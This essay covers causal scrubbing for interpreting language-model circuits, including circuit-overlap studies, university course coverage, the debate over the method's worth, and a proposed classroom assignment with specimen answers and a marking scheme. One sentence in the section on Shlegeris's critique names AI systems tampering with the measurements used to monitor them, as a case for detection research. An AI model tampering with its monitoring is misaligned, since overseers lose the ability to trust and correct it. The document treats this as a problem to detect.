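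They also found a circuit with just three connections that was right on 86.7% of prompts. It runs from the input through the first MLP to the values of head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers in the original IOI circuit, which helps explain the result. The head's queries and keys receive nothing, so it probably spreads its attention about evenly. It suppresses each name it attends to, and "John" appears twice, so it suppresses "John" more than "Mary". This gets the right answer without name movers or S-inhibition heads, but it is a poor guide to how the intact model works. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher.

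The criterion here is lenient in two ways. It checks only which name ranks higher, and it sets the other connections to zero, which removes the influence of any rival circuit. Under resampling, a rival circuit would instead raise the scores of the names in another prompt. Chen and colleagues' own comparisons suggest that fewer circuits pass stricter criteria. The two least similar circuits found by one search method shared 6% of their connections when the method had to match only the right answer, and 34% when it had to match the model's full set of probabilities. Another method was run repeatedly, changing only the order in which it examined the heads. Of all the connections it found, 4% were common to every run under zero ablation, compared with 29% under swapped activations.

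*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much the choice of ablation can mislead. In a small Qwen model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other questions had almost no effect either. Their activations were nearly constant, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

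Yavuz then tried questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying activations from the question "Who is the main character?" into 12 neurons changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each such group. Among the cases where the whole group could change the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. This was more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the data. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the general problem that when either of two causes is enough to produce an effect, removing them one at a time and watching for a change can miss both.

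Different circuits can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task close to induction. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth, ten unrelated words, and the first five again, and the model has to predict the sixth. They varied how common the words were and used swapped activations to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

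Two circuits for equally common words often differed nearly as much as a circuit for rare words and one for common words. In the largest model, pairs shared 38.5% of their connections when the words were equally common and 36.6% when they were not. Connections found for only one frequency range helped on the other ranges too, from 81% as much in the smallest model to 97% as much in the largest. In every model but the smallest, the connections common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Almost all the connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were found for every range.

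Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, to check that their method could detect a real difference. The circuits for the two rules differed in what they did as well as in which connections they used. The scoring had to be strict, because keeping every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid how much the circuits differed.

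For some pairs of IOI variants, though, neither circuit works on the other's prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found one such pair in GPT-2 small and others in the two other models it examined. These failures are better evidence of separate mechanisms than a low overlap between two lists of connections.

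## How courses have taught the method and whether it is worth teaching

In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research taught causal scrubbing to a large group of newcomers in a month-long research programme, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX). Of the five university courses from 2025 and 2026 described below, three assign the original work on one or both circuits, and one assigns Redwood's account of causal scrubbing.

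### A research programme for novices

REMIX participants each tried to explain some behaviour of a transformer, then used causal scrubbing to state the explanation and score it. The work was paid, and applicants needed Python and linear algebra but no experience in interpretability. Anyone who didn't know the transformer architecture had to build a transformer first. The plan was to spend the first week on pair programming, with a prepared curriculum and Redwood's software for rewriting a model's graph. Participants would then divide their time between their own investigations, explaining their findings, and criticising each other's results. By default, Redwood's staff chose the direction of the research.

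Redwood Research thought the main obstacle to running so many projects at once was that the field had no clear standard of evidence for explanations. The organisers expected a large group to produce unreliable work without one. A supervisor would have had to work out what each explanation implied and which experiments might refute it. With causal scrubbing, the participant writes down G, I and c, and a program derives the tests. The organisers acknowledged that the method can only reject hypotheses, but they thought it would make reviewing much more efficient.

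The method probably saved supervisors less work than hoped. A supervisor can quickly dismiss a hypothesis that scores 5%. But to judge one that scores 60%, the supervisor still has to check how the participant rewrote the graph, which texts the replacements came from and what counts as 0%.

Before the programme began, Buck Shlegeris also worried about which behaviours Redwood was studying. Its researchers had picked ones such as IOI because they looked easy to explain, which he called "streetlight interpretability", after the person who searches for lost keys only where there is light. An early attempt to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was" had found a huge number of small effects, and he guessed that most of what language models do is more like that. He thought the expected research results probably justified the cost, but said the decision was also based on training people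 and learning how to run large projects.

A critical review of Redwood from spring 2023 says that Redwood brought in 30 to 50 junior staff for REMIX. Based on conversations, the review concluded that many projects had too little mentorship and failed in ways that Redwood could have foreseen. This is second-hand, and the review doesn't name the projects. It is plausible, though, because a novice whose explanation scores 40% on a shared test knows that something is missing but may still need a supervisor to suggest what to try next.

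REMIX was also useful to people who didn't take part in it. Redwood put training material in a public code repository, and *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* used REMIX material and Redwood's software to study wrong hypotheses that pass causal scrubbing's test.

### What the training text advised

One of the training documents came from a researcher who had worked on the IOI circuit. It is written for readers who already know causal scrubbing, and mostly covers what to do before and after running the test.

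The document covers the model's behaviour before its internals. It adapts four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about animals: what the behaviour is for, how it differs between related models, how it develops during training, and what causes it. The first question separates what the training text rewards from what the model does. For IOI, the training text rewards naming a plausible indirect object, whereas GPT-2 small roughly picks a name that has not been repeated. The two give the same answer often enough to lower the loss. A learner who confuses them will write a hypothesis about a computation that the model doesn't perform.

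Next, the learner finds the least information each part of the model can carry without losing the behaviour. The document calls causal scrubbing the classical way to do this, but some datasets make the answer impossible to find. When the IOI researchers discovered that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, they couldn't tell whether the signal identified the repeated name itself, a fixed position in the text, a distance back from the current token, or a place in the order of names. In a dataset where these always go together, every version of the hypothesis gets the same score.

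The document recommends building variants of the dataset in which the rival features no longer coincide, then patching between them. The table applies this to the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The S-inhibition heads' output comes from the prompt in the first column, and the rest of the model runs on the original prompt. Each cell gives the name the model would then avoid, with every word and comma counted as one token.

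| Source of the heads' output | If the signal is the name | If it is a fixed position | If it is a distance back from the end | If it is the order of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When Tom and Mary went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" | Tom, so neither name in the original | John | John | John |
| "Yesterday, when John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | John | Mary | John | John |
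| "When John and Mary went home, John gave a drink to" | John | John | Mary | John |
| "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | John | Mary | Mary | Mary |

Each possible signal gives a different column, so the four experiments can distinguish them. A signal that combines two features, as the real one does, would give a mixture. If the model still answered "Mary" in the first row, that result alone would rule out a signal that consists only of the name, but three candidates would remain.

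The document also suggests a second kind of check, which tests an explanation outside the model's normal range. Suppose a learner thinks one component of a code-writing model records variable types. The learner can run that component on a program where x is an integer, and the rest of the model on one where x is a boolean. If the model then writes a line asserting that x is an integer, the explanation has predicted something new, which causal scrubbing never requires an explanation to do.

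On reporting, the document recommends the following:

- Write down a first account of the mechanism early, and claim too much precision rather than too little, because a precise claim is easier to prove wrong.
- State what 0% and 100% mean on the chosen metric.
- Print the standard deviation when the result may be close to the noise.
- Compute several metrics and plot the distribution, on the assumption that "You will not measure what you think you measure".
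- Write a second account of how the evidence led to the conclusion, in which each experiment decides between two named possibilities.

The preference for precision matters most for causal scrubbing, because a student marked only on the score has a reason to be vague.

### Assigned reading and coded exercises since then

Among the university courses, UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, gives causal scrubbing the most attention. It devoted one week to Redwood's main post and the next to causal abstraction. In David Bau's course at Northeastern University (2026), teams of students study how language models encode concepts from other academic fields, and one week covers circuits. Northeastern's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) is a separate seminar on making interpretability useful in practice. In spring 2026, Stanford offered a new course whose instructors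 include Atticus Geiger, one of the main developers of causal abstraction. Boston University ran a research seminar in autumn 2025.

| Course | Relevant assigned reading | Relevant practical work |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Redwood's causal scrubbing post, then causal abstraction | None listed; the group reads and discusses |
| Northeastern University, Bau's course | The IOI paper and two papers on finding circuits automatically | Notebooks for finding and tracing circuits, with path patching and ablation in class |
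| Northeastern University, actionable interpretability | Work on induction heads and on statistical tests of circuits | An introductory notebook and a research project |
| Stanford | Papers on automated causal methods | Notebooks on causal abstraction, causal mediation and the design of counterfactuals |
| Boston University | The IOI paper and the 2022 paper on induction heads | A research project |

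The Berkeley schedule presents the method as a way to treat an interpretation as a falsifiable causal claim, and the group's standing questions are what a paper claims and how to evaluate it. This approach suits Redwood's post well. But someone who has only read the post has never had to choose a baseline or decide which activations should share a random input, and the scores depend heavily on both choices.

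Stanford's schedule doesn't list causal scrubbing, but its students practise much of what the test requires. A class on designing counterfactuals covers how to choose a second input to swap activations from. For IOI, the choice is between a prompt with three unrelated names and one that repeats a different name. Why those two give different results is one of the harder points to understand about the IOI scores.

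Bau's course at Northeastern University covers the IOI circuit in the most depth. Its *Week 8* tutorial explains the seven classes of heads, path patching, and the differences between signals that arrive through a head's queries, keys and values. It lists five ways to test whether a circuit is faithful, but causal scrubbing isn't one of them. The five are ablation, prompts from outside the original distribution, adversarial prompts, interventions, and checks of necessity and sufficiency.

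In class, the students look for a circuit that recognises puns. They first write down which layers and positions they expect to matter, based on their earlier experiments. They then use a gradient-based method to rank attention heads by importance and take the top five. They copy those heads' activations from sentences with puns into sentences without them, and measure how much of the total effect the five heads account for. They also ablate the heads and see whether a classifier trained to detect puns gets worse.

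This is a good exercise in finding where a model computes a concept, but the tutorial tells students that an explanation should also cover how and why. The five heads could account for 80% of the effect whether they carry the double meaning of a word or only a sign that the sentence sounds like a joke. Students would have to choose between these two interpretations to state a causal scrubbing hypothesis with a detailed I.

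The tutorial makes two slips in describing IOI. It says that the name movers come to attend to the right name because earlier heads change their keys, but Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads act mainly on the name movers' queries. It also suggests that induction could give the right answer in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" by predicting the token that followed the first "Mary", but that token is "and". Both statements sound reasonable in a summary. Someone who had to specify in a written hypothesis which input of which head receives the real prompt would be more likely to notice the problem.

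Bau's lab covered causal scrubbing briefly in an earlier seminar. The notes for one session, *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024), present the IOI paper and its three criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The accompanying notebook lets students look at attention patterns, patch activations and measure each head's direct effect on the logits. The notes cover causal scrubbing through a different paper, about a small transformer that finds a path from a tree's root to a goal.

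That model has six layers with one attention head each. The hypothesis is that it works backwards from the goal, one step per layer, so that the head in layer l writes the node l − 1 steps above the goal. If so, that head's output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position, even if the rest of the trees differ. This is an unusually clear example for a beginner because the feature is exact and directly determines which outputs can be swapped.

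The researchers tested the parts of the mechanism one at a time, and Prakash adds that the results would be more convincing if they had also tested the whole mechanism together. Redwood's algorithm makes all its replacements in a single run for the same reason.

The notes also show how easily a definition can change between sources. For the tree model, 0% is the loss of a model that gives every answer the same probability. On that scale, Redwood's complete explanation of the parenthesis classifier would score −76% instead of 72%. Similarly, the notes use "faithfulness" for the gap in performance between the model and the circuit (0.46 for IOI), so lower is better, while elsewhere it usually means the share of the model's performance that the circuit keeps.

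### What learners take from it

There seems to be no published study of whether people who learn causal scrubbing become better at judging explanations. Northeastern University invited students in Bau's course to join a study of the course's learning outcomes, but the course site has no results. Redwood advertised REMIX with a satisfaction rating from a different programme, an earlier machine learning bootcamp whose participants gave an average of 9.2 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it.

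A few public notes give an idea of what readers find hard about the method. Cath's *Causal Scrubbing, 2022* summarises Redwood's post and describes a hypothesis as a claim that certain parts are "individually necessary and jointly sufficient" for a behaviour. "Jointly sufficient" is roughly right, but the parts need not be individually necessary, because a hypothesis that includes ten useless heads can score as well as one that leaves them out.

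The notes also say at one point that replacements for an unimportant component must come from an equivalent input, but the later walk-through correctly allows any input. Cath thought the algorithm looked "pretty hard to implement" and settled for an intuitive understanding.

Another early reader, who was writing a glossary of the field, posted a summary for people who found Redwood's posts too long. It describes the null hypothesis as the claim that everything in the model matters, and equates this with knowing nothing. But causal scrubbing allows no swaps under that claim, so the claim scores 100%, while Redwood assigns 0% to knowing nothing. The mistake is easy to make because "everything might matter" is a natural way to express ignorance.

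These are only two readers, and both understood most of the method. But people tend to notice mistakes like theirs when they run a small example and get an unexpected number, a warning they don't get from reading alone.

The same glossary writer hoped to learn from REMIX whether causal scrubbing could help people find circuits as well as check them, and how often well-meaning people would get false positives. A reply said that using it to find circuits is fairly easy. The learner replaces the output of each attention head and MLP in turn with its output on another input, notes which components hurt performance most when replaced, and then repeats the search among the components that feed into them. This is probably the easiest way to start learning the method, because a beginner can start without a hypothesis and build one from the results.

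### Shlegeris's verdict and the replies

In a later review of causal scrubbing, Shlegeris called it a solid intellectual contribution and its metric by far the most reasonable one available. He also said that it mainly produced negative results. Induction heads turned out to be less simple than many people had claimed, and the results for IOI were mediocre. A few months later, Redwood gave up interpretability research. Shlegeris was glad it had stopped and wished it had never started.

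He gave three reasons why few others had adopted the method. First, it is "moderately annoying to implement". Second, it makes explanations look bad, which he thinks is because they are bad, so researchers have little incentive to get it working. Third, the field isn't very focused on checking whether its explanations are faithful, and Redwood had not persuaded many people that a low score means an explanation is wrong in an important way.

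These reasons for avoiding the method matter less in a classroom than in research. Students have no published circuit to defend, so a low score does no harm and may teach them more than any other result in the course. The complaint about implementation is also weaker now that language models write much of the code, though students still need small cases with known answers to catch mistakes like the one in Redwood's own draft pseudocode.

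Shlegeris's deeper objection is to the goal of explaining models faithfully. He thinks that no one has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and that no one will. If so, it hardly matters how well we can measure faithfulness. He wants researchers who work with a model's internals to judge their techniques by performance on further tasks, such as detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements people use to monitor it, or training a strong model well with supervision from a weaker one.

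A commenter replying in the same thread agreed with much of this but said it understated how much people had used the method. The commenter had written their own version of causal scrubbing and applied it to small models trained on modular arithmetic, where the existing explanation "held up quite well". Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a pair of public interpretability challenges. The commenter thought the method had worked decently on many toy models and hadn't spread partly because it tended to return low scores.

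The two sides barely disagree about the facts, since Shlegeris's pessimism is about models that are not toys. They leave open whether a partial explanation is worth having. A third participant asked whether Shlegeris would also rule out finding a small set of connections that does the task, without labels for what each one computes. Someone else replied that Shlegeris meant explanations a person could fully understand, and that the prospects for unlabelled circuits probably depend on the architecture and on how small the circuit has to be.

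Success on toy models matters more for teaching than for research. Students can run toy models on a laptop, and an explanation that scores close to 100% gives them something to compare the induction and IOI results with. Without such an example, a class might conclude that every explanation fails the test.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue that included Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Neel Nanda, raised the possibility that the field is good practice for more valuable work even if it does little for safety directly. That could justify teaching causal scrubbing to people who will never use it. The habits in the REMIX document, such as stating what would count against a claim, apply to any experiment on a model. But courses could teach those habits with other methods, so the argument supports teaching rigorous testing in general more than teaching causal scrubbing in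 particular.

Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has written several guides for newcomers, listed his priorities for learners in September 2025. He advises them to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing small research projects. He considers four techniques essential: activation patching, linear probes, sparse autoencoders (which split activations into interpretable features) and looking at the texts that most strongly activate a component. He lists steering vectors and direct logit attribution as nice to have, and does not include causal scrubbing in either group. For practice, he recommends the ARENA coding tutorials, including their section on causal interventions and activation patching.

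Nanda's reasons overlap with Shlegeris's: Nanda is pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering models and prefers methods that are simple and quick to try. But he also tells learners to treat every result as false until proven otherwise, to use real baselines and to show that they haven't picked only their best examples. Causal scrubbing is a demanding way to follow the first piece of advice, and a month leaves very little time for it alongside everything else.

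Causal scrubbing is therefore most worth teaching to students who already know activation patching and are about to make a claim about a circuit. They have a concrete explanation to write down, and two or three sessions on a small model are enough for them to learn how much the claim leaves out. For students in their first month, or those who plan to work on probes or monitoring, Nanda's list is a better use of the time.

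## Setting and marking an assignment

This proposed assignment is based on the published induction and IOI experiments and is for students who already know activation patching. No course seems to have run it in this form. It should take three sessions of about two hours each.

1. Write the explanation in one sentence that names the model and the heads.
2. Fill in the form below.
3. Predict the score for each part of the hypothesis and for all parts together.
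4. Run two checks with known answers, then the separate tests, then the joint test. In the first check, the replacement text is the same as the actual text, so the loss must match the original exactly. In the second, everything that should matter comes from another text, so the score must be 0%.
5. Break down the shortfall by restoring one path at a time and by plotting the result for each prompt.
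6. Make one refinement, with a written reason, and test it on new data.
7. Report what remains unexplained, and rewrite the sentence from step 1 so that the results support it.

The first session covers steps 1 to 3, mostly on paper. The second covers step 4, and the third covers the rest.

Students predict the score before the run because almost any score seems reasonable afterwards. A student who sees 35% can easily decide that the explanation was only meant as a sketch. Predicting also makes students decide how the parts combine. Someone who expects 85% for each of the query, key and value has to predict about 61% for the joint test if they think the scores multiply, or 55% if they think the shortfalls add. A result far from the prediction is a reason to check the code. Students should also write down a score below which they would give up the explanation.

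Students can look up the published scores, so the teacher should change the list of tokens or use a different two-layer model. The scores will then differ from Redwood's, and students will have to make their own predictions.

For step 6, the IOI data from Mueller and colleagues has separate sets for finding a circuit, tuning the method and testing the result. Students can explore on the first set, choose a refinement on the second and use the public test set once. The refinement can add a path or, as Redwood Research also describes, students can start with a broad hypothesis and make it more specific while watching the score, which will usually fall.

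### The form

Another student should be able to run the test from the form alone. Here is an example for IOI.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 400 prompts from the usual templates, half with the repeated name first |
| Metric | Average logit difference, as a share of the original, with a plot of every prompt |
| Paths that matter | Duplicate-token and induction heads at S2, to the S-inhibition heads' values, to the name movers' queries at END, to the output, with the circuit's earlier inputs left intact |
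| What each carries | Whether the repeated name came first or second, until the name movers copy the other name |
| What may be swapped | Every other path between attention heads, using one prompt with three unrelated names; MLPs may carry information along the listed paths |
| Baseline | Every path takes the three-name prompt, which should give a logit difference near 0 |

The number of prompts needed depends on how much the results vary. If the standard deviation is 57 percentage points, as in Variengien's first experiment, 400 prompts give a standard error of 57 / √400 = 2.9 points.

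### Two specimen answers for induction

The scores in both answers come from Redwood's induction experiments, except for one estimate noted below. The weak answer has much higher scores.

> Induction heads find the earlier copy of a token and predict what came after it. Our hypothesis scored 98% for queries, 97% for keys and 97% for values. This confirms that induction heads work as described. The remaining few percent is noise.

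These scores are for the version that left four first-layer heads intact. The answer omits this, so a reader can't tell that those heads could pass on information from anywhere in the passage. It also omits the joint score of 91%, the dataset and the baseline.

The hypothesis for this two-layer model is that heads 1.5 and 1.6 predict the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Their queries and values use only token embeddings, and their keys use only what head 0.0 copies from the preceding position. On web passages ending in tokens for which induction tends to help, the loss was 0.160 originally and 0.213 with both heads' output taken from another passage. All replacements in a run came from that same passage. The score is the share of this increase in loss that is recovered. The predicted joint score was 61%, but the actual scores were 51% for queries, 79% for keys, 90%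 for values and 35% together, a loss of 0.194. Restoring the query's real input raised the joint score to 71%, so the largest omission is probably in the query. First-layer heads often attend to the current token, which would give the query a second copy of it. Letting these heads contribute through their average attention raised the joint score to 62%, leaving 0.020 of the 0.053 increase unexplained. The test supports these paths but does not show that the heads match identical tokens.

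The prediction is invented. The 71% is estimated from the separate scores, and a real student would have to measure it instead.

### The marking scheme

| Part | Marks | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence and form | 6 | A reader could run the test without asking a question |
| Prediction | 2 | Separate and joint scores, with reasons, written before the run |
| Tests | 4 | Both checks, all separate scores and the joint score, with losses or logit differences |
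| Shortfall | 5 | Its size, the paths and prompts where it is largest, and what is still unknown |
| Refinement | 2 | One change, with a reason, tested on new data |
| Final claim | 1 | A sentence that the results support |
| Size of the score | 0 | – |

The weak answer would get about 2 out of 20, for a recognisable explanation and three scores. The strong answer would get about 16, losing marks for not reporting the checks, the number of passages or any differences between passages, and for not testing the refinement on new data.

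Students lose no marks for a wrong prediction, because otherwise they would choose vague hypotheses whose scores are easy to predict. They also lose no marks for a refinement that lowers the hypothesis's score, if they gave a good reason for trying it.

Precision is harder to mark. Redwood Research considered a limit on how much a hypothesis could reduce the randomness of the scrubbed inputs. In a class, the marker can simply compare the "what may be swapped" entries. If two hypotheses score similarly on the same data, the one that allows more swaps should get the higher mark.

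### Which model and which test

The two-layer model is the better choice for a first attempt. It has no MLPs, so students don't have to decide how to treat them, and the induction heads have only three inputs to test. GPT-2 small is more realistic, and IOI prompts are easier to generate and sort than web passages. But the IOI circuit has 26 heads acting at different positions, and students would spend much of their time keeping track of them.

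Students also have to choose between a simplified test and the full recursive algorithm. The simplified test uses two inputs, the actual text and one other, as in the published induction and IOI experiments. For induction, it looks like this:

```
for text, other in pairs:
    A = outputs of the first-layer heads on text
    B = outputs of the first-layer heads on other
    query = embedding(text) + sum(B)
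    value = embedding(text) + sum(B)
    key = embedding(other) + sum(B without head 0.0)
          + previous_token_part(text, other)
    induction = heads 1.5 and 1.6, run on query, key, value
    rest = the other six heads, run on embedding(text) + sum(A)
    record loss(embedding(text) + sum(A) + induction + rest)
```

Here `previous_token_part` is head 0.0's output when only the information from the preceding token comes from the actual text. The pseudocode omits normalisation and positional information. Students can test the query alone by computing the key and value from the actual text.

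This version does not test what information the paths carry, but students can partly test that with one extra swap. In the IOI example, they can replace the S-inhibition heads' output with the output from a prompt that has different names in the same order. If those heads carry only the order of the names, the logit difference should stay the same.

The full algorithm tests the content of every node, but it can require many more steps. If each IOI head is its own node and every head in one class feeds every head in the next, the program works backwards and visits 3 name movers, 3 × 4 = 12 S-inhibition heads, 12 × 4 = 48 induction heads, 12 × 3 = 36 duplicate-token heads and 48 × 2 = 96 previous-token heads. That is 195 visits for 16 heads. If each class is a single node, there are five visits.

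The costs below are rough estimates.

| Version | Code | Compute | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model, two inputs | One short program | A laptop | Three sessions |
| GPT-2 small, two inputs | Longer, with separate handling of heads, positions and MLPs | A laptop, or a GPU for many repeats | Four or five sessions |
| A graph of a few hand-written functions, full algorithm | About a page | Almost none | One session |
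| GPT-2 small, full algorithm | The above, plus a generator of matching prompts | A GPU | A project of several weeks |

A class with four sessions could start with the third option and then move on to the first. The "a or b" model is a good hand-written graph because students can check their code against the known scores of 33% and 100%.

### Software in 2026

TransformerLens, a Python library for recording and replacing a language model's activations, has most of what the assignment needs. Version 3.0 came out in April 2026 with a new model loader called TransformerBridge, which uses the original code from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and supports 48 architectures (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The TransformerLens migration guide uses GPT-2 as its example. The two main commands, `run_with_cache` for recording activations and `run_with_hooks` for replacing them, work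 as before.

Many existing tutorials use the older loader, HookedTransformer. It still works in version 3, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* says the next major version will remove it. TransformerLens' *Contributing* says the loader's acceptance tests are suspended, so changes to its internals are essentially untested at that level. A teacher who relies on old notebooks should keep the same library version for the whole course.

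TransformerBridge wraps Hugging Face implementations, so a small, custom two-layer model may need the older loader or its own adapter. The teacher should check this before choosing the model.

The new loader also leaves the model's weights unchanged, while the old one rearranged them by default. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old behaviour. The rearrangement should not affect resampling scores, because it moves constants and scale factors without changing the predictions. It can affect zero ablation, because it moves a constant out of each head's values, so setting those values to zero no longer removes the constant. Students should use one setting throughout, including when they record activations to insert later.

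TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists separate access points for queries, keys and values. In GPT-2, all the heads in a layer share one query input, but each head has its own slice of the query output. A student who replaces the shared input to test one name mover will change the queries of all twelve heads in that layer. To avoid this, they can compute the altered queries in a separate run, then insert only the chosen head's slice into the main run. Students who have done Northeastern University's exercise on patching queries, keys and values separately will already have some of this code.

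Redwood's causal scrubbing code is public, but one of its developers, in a comment on Redwood Research's post, advised people to write their own because the software was probably more trouble than it was worth. Another toolkit, documented in *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, has a causal scrubbing script that runs on IOI with one command. The script outputs KL divergence, where lower is better, so its results aren't comparable with Variengien's 50% and 22%. The example command uses only 20 prompts.

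Goodfire, an interpretability company, publishes causalab, a library for testing causal models of neural networks. A copy from March 2026 lists its IOI task as outdated, so the task is a poor starting point for this assignment.

Even with these tools, the teacher still needs to do a trial run. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes replicating and understanding a piece of work before turning it into exercises, including those on IOI. A teacher who does the same will have reference scores and know how long each step takes.

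### Mistakes and how to spot them

A student might change the baseline between runs, for example by measuring one hypothesis against the loss of 0.213 with the induction heads replaced and the next against shuffled labels. Shuffled labels might give a language model a loss of about 10, in which case a scrubbed loss of 0.194 would score over 99% instead of 35%. The marking scheme requires both the score and the loss because a score that rises sharply while the loss barely changes is a sign of this mistake.

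**Resampled inputs can still carry the answer.** If a student changes the place and object in an IOI prompt but keeps the names, the answer stays the same. The second check in step 4 catches this, because the score stays near 100% when it should be 0%. The check can miss prompts with new names in the same order, which still carry the position of the repeated name. To find these, students can replace only the S-inhibition heads' output. If the logit difference falls much less than it does with a three-name prompt, the replacement probably still carries that position.

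Students may report the separate scores without the joint one. This is easy to spot if the write-up lists only the three separate scores, but their average could be mistaken for a joint score. For the usual induction explanation, that average is 73%, more than twice the joint score. The marker should ask for the loss from the run that made all the replacements together.

A student may keep adding paths to a hypothesis until the score rises. Any hypothesis reaches 100% if every path receives its real input, and chance can also raise the score. If a student tries ten paths that make no difference, and the random error in each change has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the ten will appear to add nearly 5 points on average. Signs that a student has added paths this way include a "what may be swapped" entry that keeps shrinking, no record of failed attempts, and a gain that disappears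 on new prompts.

A student who blames the shortfall on noise should give the standard error and check whether the same prompts do badly with new replacements. Variengien described the IOI measurements as "extremely noisy" but considered 100 prompts enough to interpret the averages.

### Building a false hypothesis that passes

This exercise takes about half an hour. Students give each IOI prompt a random code from 1 to 1,000 and keep the list. Their hypothesis is that GPT-2 small's output depends only on the code, which is false because the model never receives the code.

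To test it, they replace the model's output on each prompt with its output on a random prompt that has the same code. As in the full algorithm, the random prompt can be the original one. They then measure the logit difference between the original prompt's two names.

With 100 prompts, most codes occur only once, so the program usually replaces a prompt's output with itself. When it does draw a different prompt, the output favours neither of the original names on average. The expected score is therefore the share of draws that return the original prompt. For N prompts and K codes, this is

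(K / N) × (1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴺ)

| Prompts | Expected score with 1,000 codes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10% |

Students should predict the first score before they run the test, then work out why adding prompts lowers it. Counting how often the program drew a different prompt shows the problem immediately. Looking at individual samples, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends, doesn't help much here, because nearly every prompt keeps its original output.

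The same thing can happen with a sensible hypothesis. Suppose the feature is the repeated name, and each prompt's repeated name is chosen at random from a list of 100. In a dataset of 100 prompts, about 63% of draws will return the original prompt. With 2,000 prompts, about 5% will. Students who use the full algorithm should report this percentage next to their score.
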